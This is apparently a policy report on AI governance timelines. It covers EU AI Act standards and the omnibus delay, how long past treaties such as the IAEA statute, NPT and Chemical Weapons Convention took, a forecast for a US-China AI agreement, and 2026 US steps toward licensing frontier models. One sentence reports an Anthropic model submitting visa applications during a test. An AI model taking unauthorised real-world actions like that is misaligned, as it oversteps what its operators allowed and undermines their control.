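The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. The two standards bodies missed their first deadline, April 2025, and then a second one in August. They adopted the first standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert), three years and five months after the request.

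This was only a little slower than ISO's usual pace. The original deadline had allowed just 23 months for a set of standards on a new subject. Standards take time in other areas too. The first standard supporting the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, appeared on 18 November 2026 (European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*), nearly two years after the law entered into force.

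EN 18286 covers how a company organises, controls and documents its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) lists risk management, cybersecurity and logging among the areas other standards will cover. The standards on risk management and cybersecurity would be closer to what a licensing authority needs, but in October they were still in development.

The Commission proposed an omnibus law to postpone the high-risk duties on 19 November 2025. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of those duties would have applied. The whole process took eight months, so the EU can legislate quickly when it faces a fixed date and the change is fairly small.

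In the omnibus's recitals, which give the reasons for the law, the legislators attribute the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Both problems were real, and both standards deadlines had passed before the Commission proposed any delay, but these problems didn't force one. Harmonised standards are optional, so the duties could have applied without them, though with higher costs for companies and more uncertainty. The legislators judged that the extra cost wasn't worth it. They kept the original timetable for general-purpose models, which also had no standards.

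It is harder to say how much lobbying contributed. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed a shorter pause for the high-risk duties only. *Governing rapid technological change* treats the omnibus as deregulation in response to geopolitical competition. The text partly supports that reading, since several of the changes are unrelated to missing standards. The omnibus narrows the definition of a safety component, weakens the duty to make staff competent in AI, and lets more companies use a simplified quality system. But it also tightens the rules by banning apps that undress people in photographs.

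The postponement probably had more than one cause. The late standards gave the Commission a respectable reason to postpone, and industry pressure probably made it more willing to use it.

### Preparation or lost protection

People who welcome the delay say that companies can't reasonably be expected to comply with rules before those rules have been fully explained. Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body, says in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* that the aim is to give companies the standards and guidelines before the duties start. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks, which use AI to assess borrowers, welcomed the extra time. Some of the help will still arrive late. The omnibus gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring systems after sale, three months before the first high-risk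 duties apply.

Because of the delay, someone whom a faulty hiring program rejects in early 2027 will not have the protection that the original Act promised from August 2026. The delay can also have lasting effects. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can generally keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A later date therefore exempts more systems. The US Food and Drug Administration faced a similar stock of older drugs after 1962 and took 22 years to review nearly all of them. AI developers change their products more often than drug makers do, so their exemptions may end sooner.

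The Commission first suggested that the start of the high-risk duties depend on when the standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date (Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The final law instead has fixed dates, which companies can plan around, but the duties won't start sooner if the standards are ready early.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues instead that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and only gave Brussels more time. If so, the EU will have the same argument again in 2027. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman also called for more openness in the development of AI standards, which largely determine what the law means in practice (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Opening up the standards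 committees may be right, but it is unlikely to speed up their work.

The omnibus did not change the dates for frontier models, so the dispute over them is about enforcement. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups and supporters including the AI researcher Stuart Russell object that the most demanding duties rely on what developers report about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The 29 European experts consulted in 2024 for *Governing rapid technological change* broadly agreed that AI rules would last only if governments implemented and enforced them well, and thought this mattered more than the rules' scope or technical detail.

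### Finding the staff

The AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers were about to begin, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission had set up the office about two and a half years earlier. Lawfare reports that Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, considers the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In the omnibus, legislators told the Commission to give the office enough permanent experts to do its work within a reasonable time.

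The staff shortage has not changed any date for general-purpose models, but it restricts what the office can do with its powers, because 36 people can examine only a limited number of models and developers release new ones every few months. Missing national authorities, by contrast, were part of the official case for postponing the high-risk duties.

Britain built a testing team faster. The government announced a £100 million taskforce on frontier models in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. By May 2024, 13 months after the announcement, the institute had about 30 technical staff and had published its first test results. The United States announced its own institute in November 2023, inside the federal standards agency. The US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to their models, and that autumn the two institutes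 jointly tested an Anthropic model. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Both governments moved quickly in large part because they didn't wait for a licensing law. Their institutes tested models that companies chose to show them and could not block a release. A licensing authority would need lawyers, inspectors, and examiners whose decisions could survive an appeal. Still, hiring about 30 technical people in a little over a year is a useful benchmark, and it is close to the pace at which the Atomic Energy Commission built up its reactor hazards team in the 1950s. A government that began hiring before it had a law could have a small testing team ready when the law passed. Growing that team to the 160 people Pour Demain has in mind would probably take several more years.

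## How long did past international agreements take?

Governments have taken three or four years on average to get from formal talks or a first written proposal to a signed security agreement. These averages exclude the years before the talks and after the signing, which were often longer. Six treaties on aviation, nuclear energy, weapons and the ozone layer show where the time went. In 2023, Oliver Guest of the think tank Rethink Priorities used a larger set of agreements to forecast how long the United States and China would need to agree on limits for AI training.

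### Civil aviation

The Chicago Convention, which still governs international flights, took about three months from proposal to signature. In September 1944 the US government invited 55 states to a conference, and 54 came. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which the convention created, records that 52 of them had signed when the conference closed on 7 December.

The treaty needed 26 ratifications. The last of these had arrived by 5 March 1947, according to ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, and the treaty entered into force on 4 April, 28 months after signature. The delegates in Chicago had expected a wait, so they also signed an interim agreement that set up a provisional organisation. Its council was meeting in Montreal by June 1945, almost two years before the treaty took effect.

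The delegates also had earlier work to build on. A conference in Paris had failed in 1910, but a 1919 convention had settled that each state controls the air above its territory. The delegates left most of the hardest commercial question, which airlines could fly which routes, to deals between pairs of countries.

ICAO had no power to catch violators. It writes standards, and each state enforces them on its own airlines. ICAO began compulsory audits of that enforcement only in January 1999, almost 52 years after its founding convention entered into force. Governments could set up an AI body on this model quickly, but it wouldn't show them whether a rival was breaking the rules.

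### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. These checks are called safeguards. The leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada first proposed them publicly in November 1945 (Fischer, 2007, *Nuclear Safeguards*). Two months later, the United Nations set up a commission on atomic energy. The American plan would have given an international authority control of all potentially dangerous atomic activities, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban on atomic weapons. The commission tried for three years to reconcile the two and failed (Wedekind, 1997, *Years in Review*), and the first Soviet bomb test in 1949 effectively ended its role.

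President Eisenhower proposed a more modest agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. The Soviet Union dismissed the idea at first, and in May 1954 the United States told it that it would go ahead anyway. Eight Western-aligned countries, several of them uranium producers, began drafting the agency's statute in early 1955. The Soviet Union joined the talks that July. In October 1956, 81 nations approved the statute unanimously, and it entered into force on 29 July 1957, less than four years after Eisenhower's speech.

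States agreed easily partly because joining the IAEA committed them to little. According to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, a member's only legal obligation was to pay its share of the agency's costs. A member had to accept inspections only if it received the agency's help or volunteered for them.

Setting up inspections took longer than negotiating the treaty. Fischer, who had helped negotiate the statute, later wrote that for several years the agency had "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard". In June 1958 India proposed, with Soviet support, that the agency not set up a safeguards division for the time being. The governing board rejected the proposal by 17 votes to 6, and the division got its first staff member the next month. The board approved rules for inspecting smaller reactors in January 1961. That June it approved rules for inspectors, which let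 a government reject any individual inspector and required at least a week's notice of an ordinary visit.

The first inspection was of a small research reactor in Norway. It took place in 1961 according to Wedekind's chronology, which the agency published, or in 1962 according to Fischer. That was at least seven years after Eisenhower's speech and about four or five years after the statute entered into force.

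Politics caused much of this delay. The Soviet Union opposed the early rules but reversed its position in June 1963. Within five years, the board had extended the system to reactors of every size, reprocessing plants and fuel factories. Fischer attributes the reversal mainly to Soviet worry about West Germany's nuclear programme. By 1964 both superpowers wanted inspections, although the work was technically no easier than in 1960.

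### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Ireland first proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958. States could sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) from July 1968, and it entered into force on 5 March 1970. It required member states without nuclear weapons to put all their peaceful nuclear material under IAEA safeguards.

The negotiators had learned from the IAEA's slow start and wrote deadlines into the treaty. A state that had already ratified had to begin negotiating its safeguards agreement within 180 days of entry into force and finish within 18 months of starting. The agency had an inspectorate by then, with agreements covering 68 research reactors and ten power reactors. A committee open to all IAEA members wrote the outline for the new agreements in only eight months, from June 1970 to March 1971. Finland signed the first one in 1971.

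The countries with the largest civilian nuclear industries took much longer. Japan and five members of Euratom, the Western European nuclear community, would not ratify the NPT until they knew exactly what inspectors could do on their territory. Euratom's members wanted their own inspectors to do the work, with the IAEA making only spot checks. The two sides signed a compromise in April 1973, but it did not enter into force until February 1977, and they were still settling details for individual plants in March 1979. Japan insisted on terms like Euratom's, and its agreement entered into force in December 1977, 19 years after the Irish proposal.

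States with advanced AI industries would probably bargain just as hard, since they would have the most secrets to protect. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes the path to an AI equivalent of the nuclear regime as "similarly long". The nuclear regime took decades, and the paper says the new institutions may take years or decades.

### Chemical weapons

In 1925, governments banned the use of chemical weapons in war but still allowed countries to make them. Talks on a complete ban started in 1980, according to Peace Magazine's *The Chemical Weapons Ban*. The main difficulty was inspection at short notice. The United States proposed it in a draft treaty in 1984, and the Soviet Union accepted the principle only in 1987. The negotiators adopted the Chemical Weapons Convention on 3 September 1992, after 12 years of negotiation according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament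 office.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature on 13 January 1993. SIPRI's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a fact sheet from the Stockholm peace research institute, called it the most comprehensive disarmament treaty ever negotiated. It could enter into force only 180 days after the 65th ratification, which meant 29 April 1997, more than four years after it opened for signature.

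During those four years, a preparatory commission wrote the inspection procedures and built up the future inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW (2020) credits the commission and the earlier negotiators with creating the regime. By the first week of June 1997, inspectors were at a plant in Utah that destroyed chemical weapons. The OPCW took five weeks to get that far, compared with four years or more for the IAEA.

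Chemical Weapons Convention inspectors did not reach American chemical companies until May 2000, because the United States first had to pass a law and write rules for inspecting private firms. That delay is the more relevant one for AI, since private companies build most frontier models. Many countries were also missing at the start. Disarmament Diplomacy's *CWC Conference* (1997) reported that only 89 of the 165 signatories had ratified by mid-May 1997. Russia, which had the largest declared stockpile, did not ratify until that November.

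The Biological Weapons Convention was much quicker because it included no inspections, and it still has no inspectorate. Britain proposed the ban in 1968, states signed it in 1972, and it entered into force in 1975. The Soviet Union then ran a secret biological weapons programme until defectors exposed it (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

### The ozone layer

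In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The UN's environment programme decided in May 1981 to start work on a treaty. Governments signed the Vienna Convention on 22 March 1985, but it set no limit on CFCs and committed its signatories to little beyond research and cooperation.

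Nordic countries had proposed limits in 1983 without success. Two months after the Vienna signing, British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Formal talks on limits opened in December 1986, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It entered into force on 1 January 1989, and its first limit, a freeze on CFC consumption in richer countries, applied from that July. Governments therefore signed the protocol nine months after formal talks opened, about four years after the Nordic proposal and 13 years after the scientific warning of 1974.

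The Montreal Protocol works without international inspectors. Governments report their own production and trade, and scientists can detect large violations by measuring the air, as they did in 2018 when they found unexpected emissions of a banned CFC. Air measurements can't reveal a secret training run, so an AI agreement without inspections would be riskier.

Climate negotiators also began with a general convention and added limits in a protocol, with a slower result. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, according to Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*

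### From proposal to inspection

The table counts from the first serious proposal for each agreement. Counting the IAEA from the 1945 declaration would add eight years.

| Agreement | Starting event | Start to signature or approval | Signature or approval to entry into force | Entry into force to first working inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Convention | US invitation, September 1944 | 3 months | 2 years 4 months | Almost 52 years, to compulsory audits of states |
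| IAEA statute | Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | 2 years 10 months | 9 months | 4 to 5 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Irish proposal, 1958 | About 10 years | 1 year 8 months | More than a year to Finland's agreement; about 7 years to those of Euratom and Japan |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Start of talks, 1980 | About 13 years | 4 years 3 months | 5 weeks; 3 years for American companies |
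| Vienna Convention | UN decision to begin, May 1981 | 3 years 10 months | 3 years 6 months | No inspections |
| Montreal Protocol | Nordic proposal, 1983 | About 4 years | 1 year 3 months | No inspections; first limit after 6 months |

For the NPT, the last column gives the dates of the agreements that allowed inspections, because the IAEA was already inspecting some plants under older arrangements.

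The three agreements that led to inspections of weapons or nuclear material took the longest to become effective. The IAEA took about eight years to go from proposal to first inspection, and the chemical weapons ban took about 17. The NPT took 19 years to cover Japan and most of Western Europe. States signed quickly when they promised little or were left to enforce the agreement themselves. This is only a rough pattern because there are so few cases, but it makes sense that governments would argue more over a treaty that lets foreigners inspect their factories.

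The number of countries also affects how long an agreement takes. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38% cut. The later round also covered many more subjects, so the number of parties explains only part of the difference. An agreement between the United States and China alone would avoid some of this delay.

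### Guest's forecast for an AI agreement

Guest considered an agreement that would ban training runs highly likely to produce powerful misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Negotiators would identify risky runs by proxies such as the amount of computing power used. Inspectors, features built into chips and a dedicated institution would check compliance, and members might also keep advanced chips from countries outside the agreement. He assumed that the United States and China would both have to join. He thought it at least 40% likely that the agreement could begin as something less formal than a treaty.

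He didn't expect governments to accept such limits in ordinary times. He thought it about 90% likely that the agreement would first require a "risk awareness moment" among policymakers in at least one of the two countries. By this he meant the point after which concern about extreme AI risk makes drastic measures possible, though not inevitable. One worried country might be enough, because it could offer the other something in return for joining.

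To estimate how long the negotiators would then need, Guest started with historical averages. He chose five groups of past agreements, called reference classes, and weighted each by how relevant he thought it was to AI.

| Reference class | What the clock measures | Weight | Mean time | Weight × time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia | Start of formal talks to signature | 10% | 3.4 years | 0.34 |
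| First agreements on key types of nuclear weapon | Start of formal talks to signature | 20% | 3.9 years | 0.78 |
| Safeguards agreements between the IAEA and richer states | Joining the NPT to entry into force of the safeguards agreement | 20% | 9.4 years | 1.88 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | First written proposal to signature | 20% | 2.9 years | 0.58 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | First written proposal to signature | 30% | 3.2 years | 0.96 |

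The last column adds up to 4.54, which Guest rounds to 4.5 years. The figures for multilateral agreements come from *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli, 2011), which analyses 168 negotiations. *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, by Gilligan and Simonelli, describes the underlying data. These cover several issue areas, so this is a broad comparison.

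Guest then adjusted for how he expected AI to differ. The biggest adjustment was for motivation, since leaders who feared a catastrophe would hurry. He made a medium-sized adjustment for better technology, such as language models that could suggest compromises, and a small one for work that researchers could do in advance. He made two small adjustments in the other direction, because AI is somewhat harder to verify than many of the weapons in his comparison and because international agreements have become rarer since the Cold War. He also noted that even frightened governments might negotiate slowly while they learned which safety measures worked.

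Guest forecast that it would take about four years to get from the risk awareness moments to a signed agreement, with a 90% interval of two to eight years. He started counting earlier than in most of his historical data, so the forecast includes the time needed to start talks, which he expected to add only months.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that treaties can take years to negotiate, and that even superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might not speed this up dramatically. An AI system can draft a compromise in seconds, but a president still has to persuade the senators who vote on it.

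The four-year forecast also applies only if serious negotiations begin, by which Guest meant talks that would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe or a point of no return came first. He put the chance of such talks at about 40%, even after risk awareness moments among policymakers and the public in both countries and a strong campaign by people worried about AI. He gave a 60% chance that the United States and some of its allies would informally agree on what they wanted from China, and a 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow, for a combined chance of 42%.

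### How much depends on the weights

Guest's weights are personal judgements, but most of them hardly affect the estimate. Four of the five averages lie between 2.9 and 3.9 years, so moving weight among those four can't change the estimate by much. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes START, the 1991 nuclear arms reduction treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, as perhaps the closest precedent for limits on AI. Guest gave the class that includes START a weight of only 10%. That class averages 3.4 years, so a larger weight would make the estimate slightly shorter.

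The safeguards class is the exception. The other four classes carry 80% of the weight and contribute 2.66 years, so the weighted average without safeguards is about 3.3 years (2.66 / 0.8). Each ten percentage points of weight on safeguards adds roughly 0.6 years.

There is a good case for dropping that class from an estimate of negotiating time, because it measures from when a state joins the NPT to when its safeguards agreement enters into force. That includes years when nobody may have been negotiating. Some states had little nuclear material and no reason to hurry. Saudi Arabia, for example, joined the NPT in 1988 and brought its safeguards agreement into force in 2009. The measure also leaves out the hardest bargaining, because Japan and the Euratom states negotiated before they ratified. Japan took 18 months by Guest's method of counting.

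But only this class shows how long states took to bring an inspection agreement into force. Anyone who leaves it out should estimate the time for inspections separately. Guest's data suggest that governments need about 3.3 years to sign an agreement, plus however long it takes to make verification work.

Individual agreements can also take much more or less time than the 3.4-year average. The first START treaty took nine years of on-and-off talks, from June 1982 to July 1991. Its successor, New START, took about a year, from 2009 to 2010, because the negotiators could reuse much of the earlier treaty's inspection system. The first AI agreement would have nothing similar to copy, so the nine-year case deserves more weight than it has in the average.

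The design of an agreement probably also affects how long it takes to negotiate. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) found that, in a random sample of agreements, those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with an end date and other short-term agreements. Governments may argue longer over terms they expect to live with for decades. START had a 15-year limit. A permanent halt to dangerous training runs could therefore take longer to negotiate than Guest's averages suggest, and a five-year halt could take less time. Simonelli found that security negotiations also lasted longer when an international organisation made the first proposal, which slightly supports Guest's assumption that Washington and Beijing would lead.

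### Would an agreement take effect soon after signature?

Guest thought there was around a 70% chance that, within six months of signing, the agreement would be fully in force or the parties would mostly be following it informally. He argued that leaders frightened enough to sign would want protection at once and might start complying during the talks to show good faith, and that negotiators would have time to work out verification details before anyone signed. He said he had not looked at how long verification usually takes to set up, and that two more months of study might move his estimate to anywhere between 40% and 80%.

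The best precedent for his view is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. It entered into force less than six months after signature, and inspections began a month later. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States created a dedicated inspection agency for the treaty in 1988. New START entered into force ten months after signature.

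Other nuclear agreements were slower. The first START treaty entered into force in December 1994, more than three years after signature, largely because the Soviet Union had broken up and the parties had to bring in three of its successor states. START II never entered into force. The chemical weapons inspectors were ready on time, but only because their preparatory commission had four years to prepare while countries ratified the treaty.

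Six months looks possible for two governments that already know what they will inspect and how. It seems optimistic for a first agreement on AI, unless engineers test the monitoring equipment before the signing. The governments could start complying informally sooner, but neither could be very sure that the other was doing so. That matters because Guest himself thought a long delay was most likely if the two countries distrusted each other and needed complex verification.

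Inspections can also stop. Russia halted New START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, while saying it would keep to the warhead limits. The treaty expired in February 2026.

### Years before the talks

Guest acknowledges that his data leave out progress before formal negotiations, an omission that can have a large effect. His class of first nuclear agreements contains only the NPT, the 1987 missile treaty, and SALT I, which limited long-range missiles in 1972. Formal talks took about two and a half years for SALT I and six for the missile treaty. An average of 3.9 years for all three therefore implies about three years for the NPT, so he must count its negotiations from around 1965.

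If the count starts with Ireland's 1958 proposal instead, the NPT took almost ten years. This raises the class average from 3.9 to about 6.1 years, and Guest's overall average from 4.5 to about five. Using similarly early start dates for START or SALT would raise the averages further, but would also count idle years.

Guest would presumably reply that a risk awareness moment replaces this early period, because policymakers would already be alarmed and wouldn't need seven years of Irish speeches to persuade them. That is reasonable if the alarm comes with some agreement about what to do. After Hiroshima, the American and Soviet governments both took atomic weapons extremely seriously, but their talks on international control still collapsed within four years.

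### The agreements that never arrived

All of Guest's examples, like the four licensing regimes, are successes. His averages leave out efforts that failed or are still going on, because these have no completion time, a problem known as survivorship bias.

Suppose ten negotiations start in the same year. Five succeed, after two, three, three, four and five years, and the other five are still deadlocked after 20 years. The successful ones took 3.4 years on average, but at the start, each negotiation had only a one in two chance of producing an agreement within five years.

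Averages of how long treaties took to negotiate leave out talks that are deadlocked or unfinished. In December 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to ban the production of fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons. Diplomats agreed on a negotiating mandate in 1995 and set up a committee in 1998, which met for a few weeks. Pakistan later blocked talks, partly because a ban on new production would leave India with a larger stock than Pakistan's. After 33 years there is still no treaty. Talks on autonomous weapons have also not yet produced a binding text.

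Moser and Rose's *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* begins with the Doha round of world trade talks, which had then been "dragging on for over a decade". Moser and Rose measured how long 88 regional trade agreements took from the start of talks to their conclusion, which excludes unfinished talks such as Doha.

Measuring only the time to signature misses treaties that are signed but never take effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, after less than three years of formal talks. It would look like a quick success in Guest's data, but it has never entered into force, because all 44 states named in the treaty must ratify it first and several have refused.

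Guest partly allows for failure by forecasting separately whether serious talks would start. The four years are meant to describe only the cases that succeed, and the other 60% covers the rest. This is a sensible way to divide the problem, but it means that only the 40% figure accounts for the missing failures, and that figure isn't based on historical data. Guest searched for a dataset showing what share of proposed agreements governments conclude, found none, and based the figure on his own sense of how the two governments would behave.

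The split also assumes that someone can tell serious talks from hopeless ones. When the Soviet delegation walked out of the missile talks in Geneva in November 1983, an observer could reasonably have concluded that they had failed, but the Soviet Union and the United States signed a treaty four years later. The fissile material talks looked promising in 1995, when the diplomats had just agreed on their mandate, but they have not produced a treaty.

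## How far have national governments got with licensing AI?

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI models and revoke licences when necessary. More than three and a half years later, Congress has passed no such law. But the Trump administration forced two models offline in June 2026 and got OpenAI to hold back a third, so American developers already have good reason to ask the government before releasing a model. California and New York require disclosure by law, and China has vetted chatbots before public release since 2023.

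### Three years of proposals

The senators who led the hearing, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, took up the idea within four months. Their framework of September 2023, an outline with no legal text, called for an independent body to license and audit companies that build advanced general-purpose models.

By 2025, two years after proposing a licensing body, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were asking for less. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make the Department of Energy evaluate whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and send Congress a detailed plan for federal oversight within 360 days, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns against building superintelligence. The bill's text, published by Congress.wiki, lists licensing requirements among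 the things the plan should recommend.

President Trump had opposed such rules and revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. His administration changed course after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. A draft order in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer passed it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump signed a version with a 30-day period on 2 June.

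Developers could choose whether to take part. Federal agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the arrangements (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). They could move faster than agencies usually do partly because the order relies on the president's discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking. Heath criticises this in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) as a way of escaping accountability.

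Section 3(c) of the order rules out using it to create mandatory licensing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, takes this as a rejection of "an FDA for AI", but points out that the same section sets up a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities, which a mandatory licensing system would also need.

### Does a release now need approval?

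On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and its public version, Fable. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable. In practice, both models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

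Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said it did not want this to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, 12 days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for general release.

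The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing, and that the programme is "voluntary" in name only. The centre is a left-leaning advocacy group and a frequent critic of Trump. Adam Conner, who wrote the article, made a similar case in Lawfare, so the two articles count as one opinion. But the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had reached the same conclusion by 26 June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The Axios newsletter *AI+ Government* describes a looser arrangement, in which the government repeatedly intervenes in particular companies without clear rules.

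These accounts disagree more about what to call the arrangement than about what happened. A developer that released its most capable model over the administration's objections would risk losing access to its customers, as Anthropic did, so in practice it needs approval. However, the direct evidence for this is only one withdrawal and one delayed launch, both in June.

The arrangement still lacks most parts of a licensing regime. No statute requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said in mid-October that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that officials can suspend a company's main product with little warning,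 under secret criteria. The executive branch also has no clear authority to require testing before release, for reasons that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, discussed with Lawfare.

The first model was taken offline ten days after the order, a far shorter lead time than that of any regime in the earlier sections. The administration saved time by using trade powers it already had and skipping the tests, published rules and appeals that slowed the other regimes. A later president could drop the practice just as quickly, and a court might stop it sooner if a developer sued.

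### Bills and pledges in the second half of 2026

Members of Congress began writing their own rules in the same weeks. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

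On 23 July they introduced its core as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main duties as risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier requirements for larger developers. The draft became a bill in seven weeks, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called fast for Congress on any subject. Also on 23 July, two other members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow those systems down or shut them off, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

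The Senate looked ready to follow in September. Gold (2026) reported on the 10th, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. By the 29th the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said the parties still disagreed about the text. He and his Democratic partner, Amy Klobuchar, expected no committee action before the November election. Opponents also blocked a separate bill that would have given the government 45 days with a model before its release, compared with the 30 days allowed by the June order.

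On 29 September, the day that report appeared, the White House announced an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord contained four commitments and no dates. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees the accord. It adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October, which began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. At the meeting, members commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules. The task force's leaders warned developers that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents, after an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications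 during a test.

On 3 December the companies agreed to the first deadlines, which Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) lists. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

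Three months is a short time to go from a pledge to a hired auditor, but a company that misses the date breaks no law, and each company sets its own minimum standards. The accord would not count as a government response under Liu's strict test, though the June export controls would. The accord could still make a later regime quicker to set up if it trains auditors whom a regulator can use, as Britain's voluntary fertility inspectors did before 1991.

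### What the three main bills would require

By the first week of December, Congress had three substantial proposals to consider. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, had outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then released a discussion draft. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, which no longer had Obernolte as a formal sponsor.

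*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares bills that would each put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, a sharp change from the June draft.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Required for advanced models | No general licence, but models must meet government safety standards | No licence and no binding federal safety standards |
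| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Who can stop a release | The government, by withholding approval or blocking a dangerous model | The Commerce Secretary | The government, if a model is dangerous |

Only the MONITOR Act would create a licensing regime in the sense used here, because it would make developers wait for permission. The SAFE draft is closer to the American drug law of 1938, under which a manufacturer could sell a new drug unless the regulator objected.

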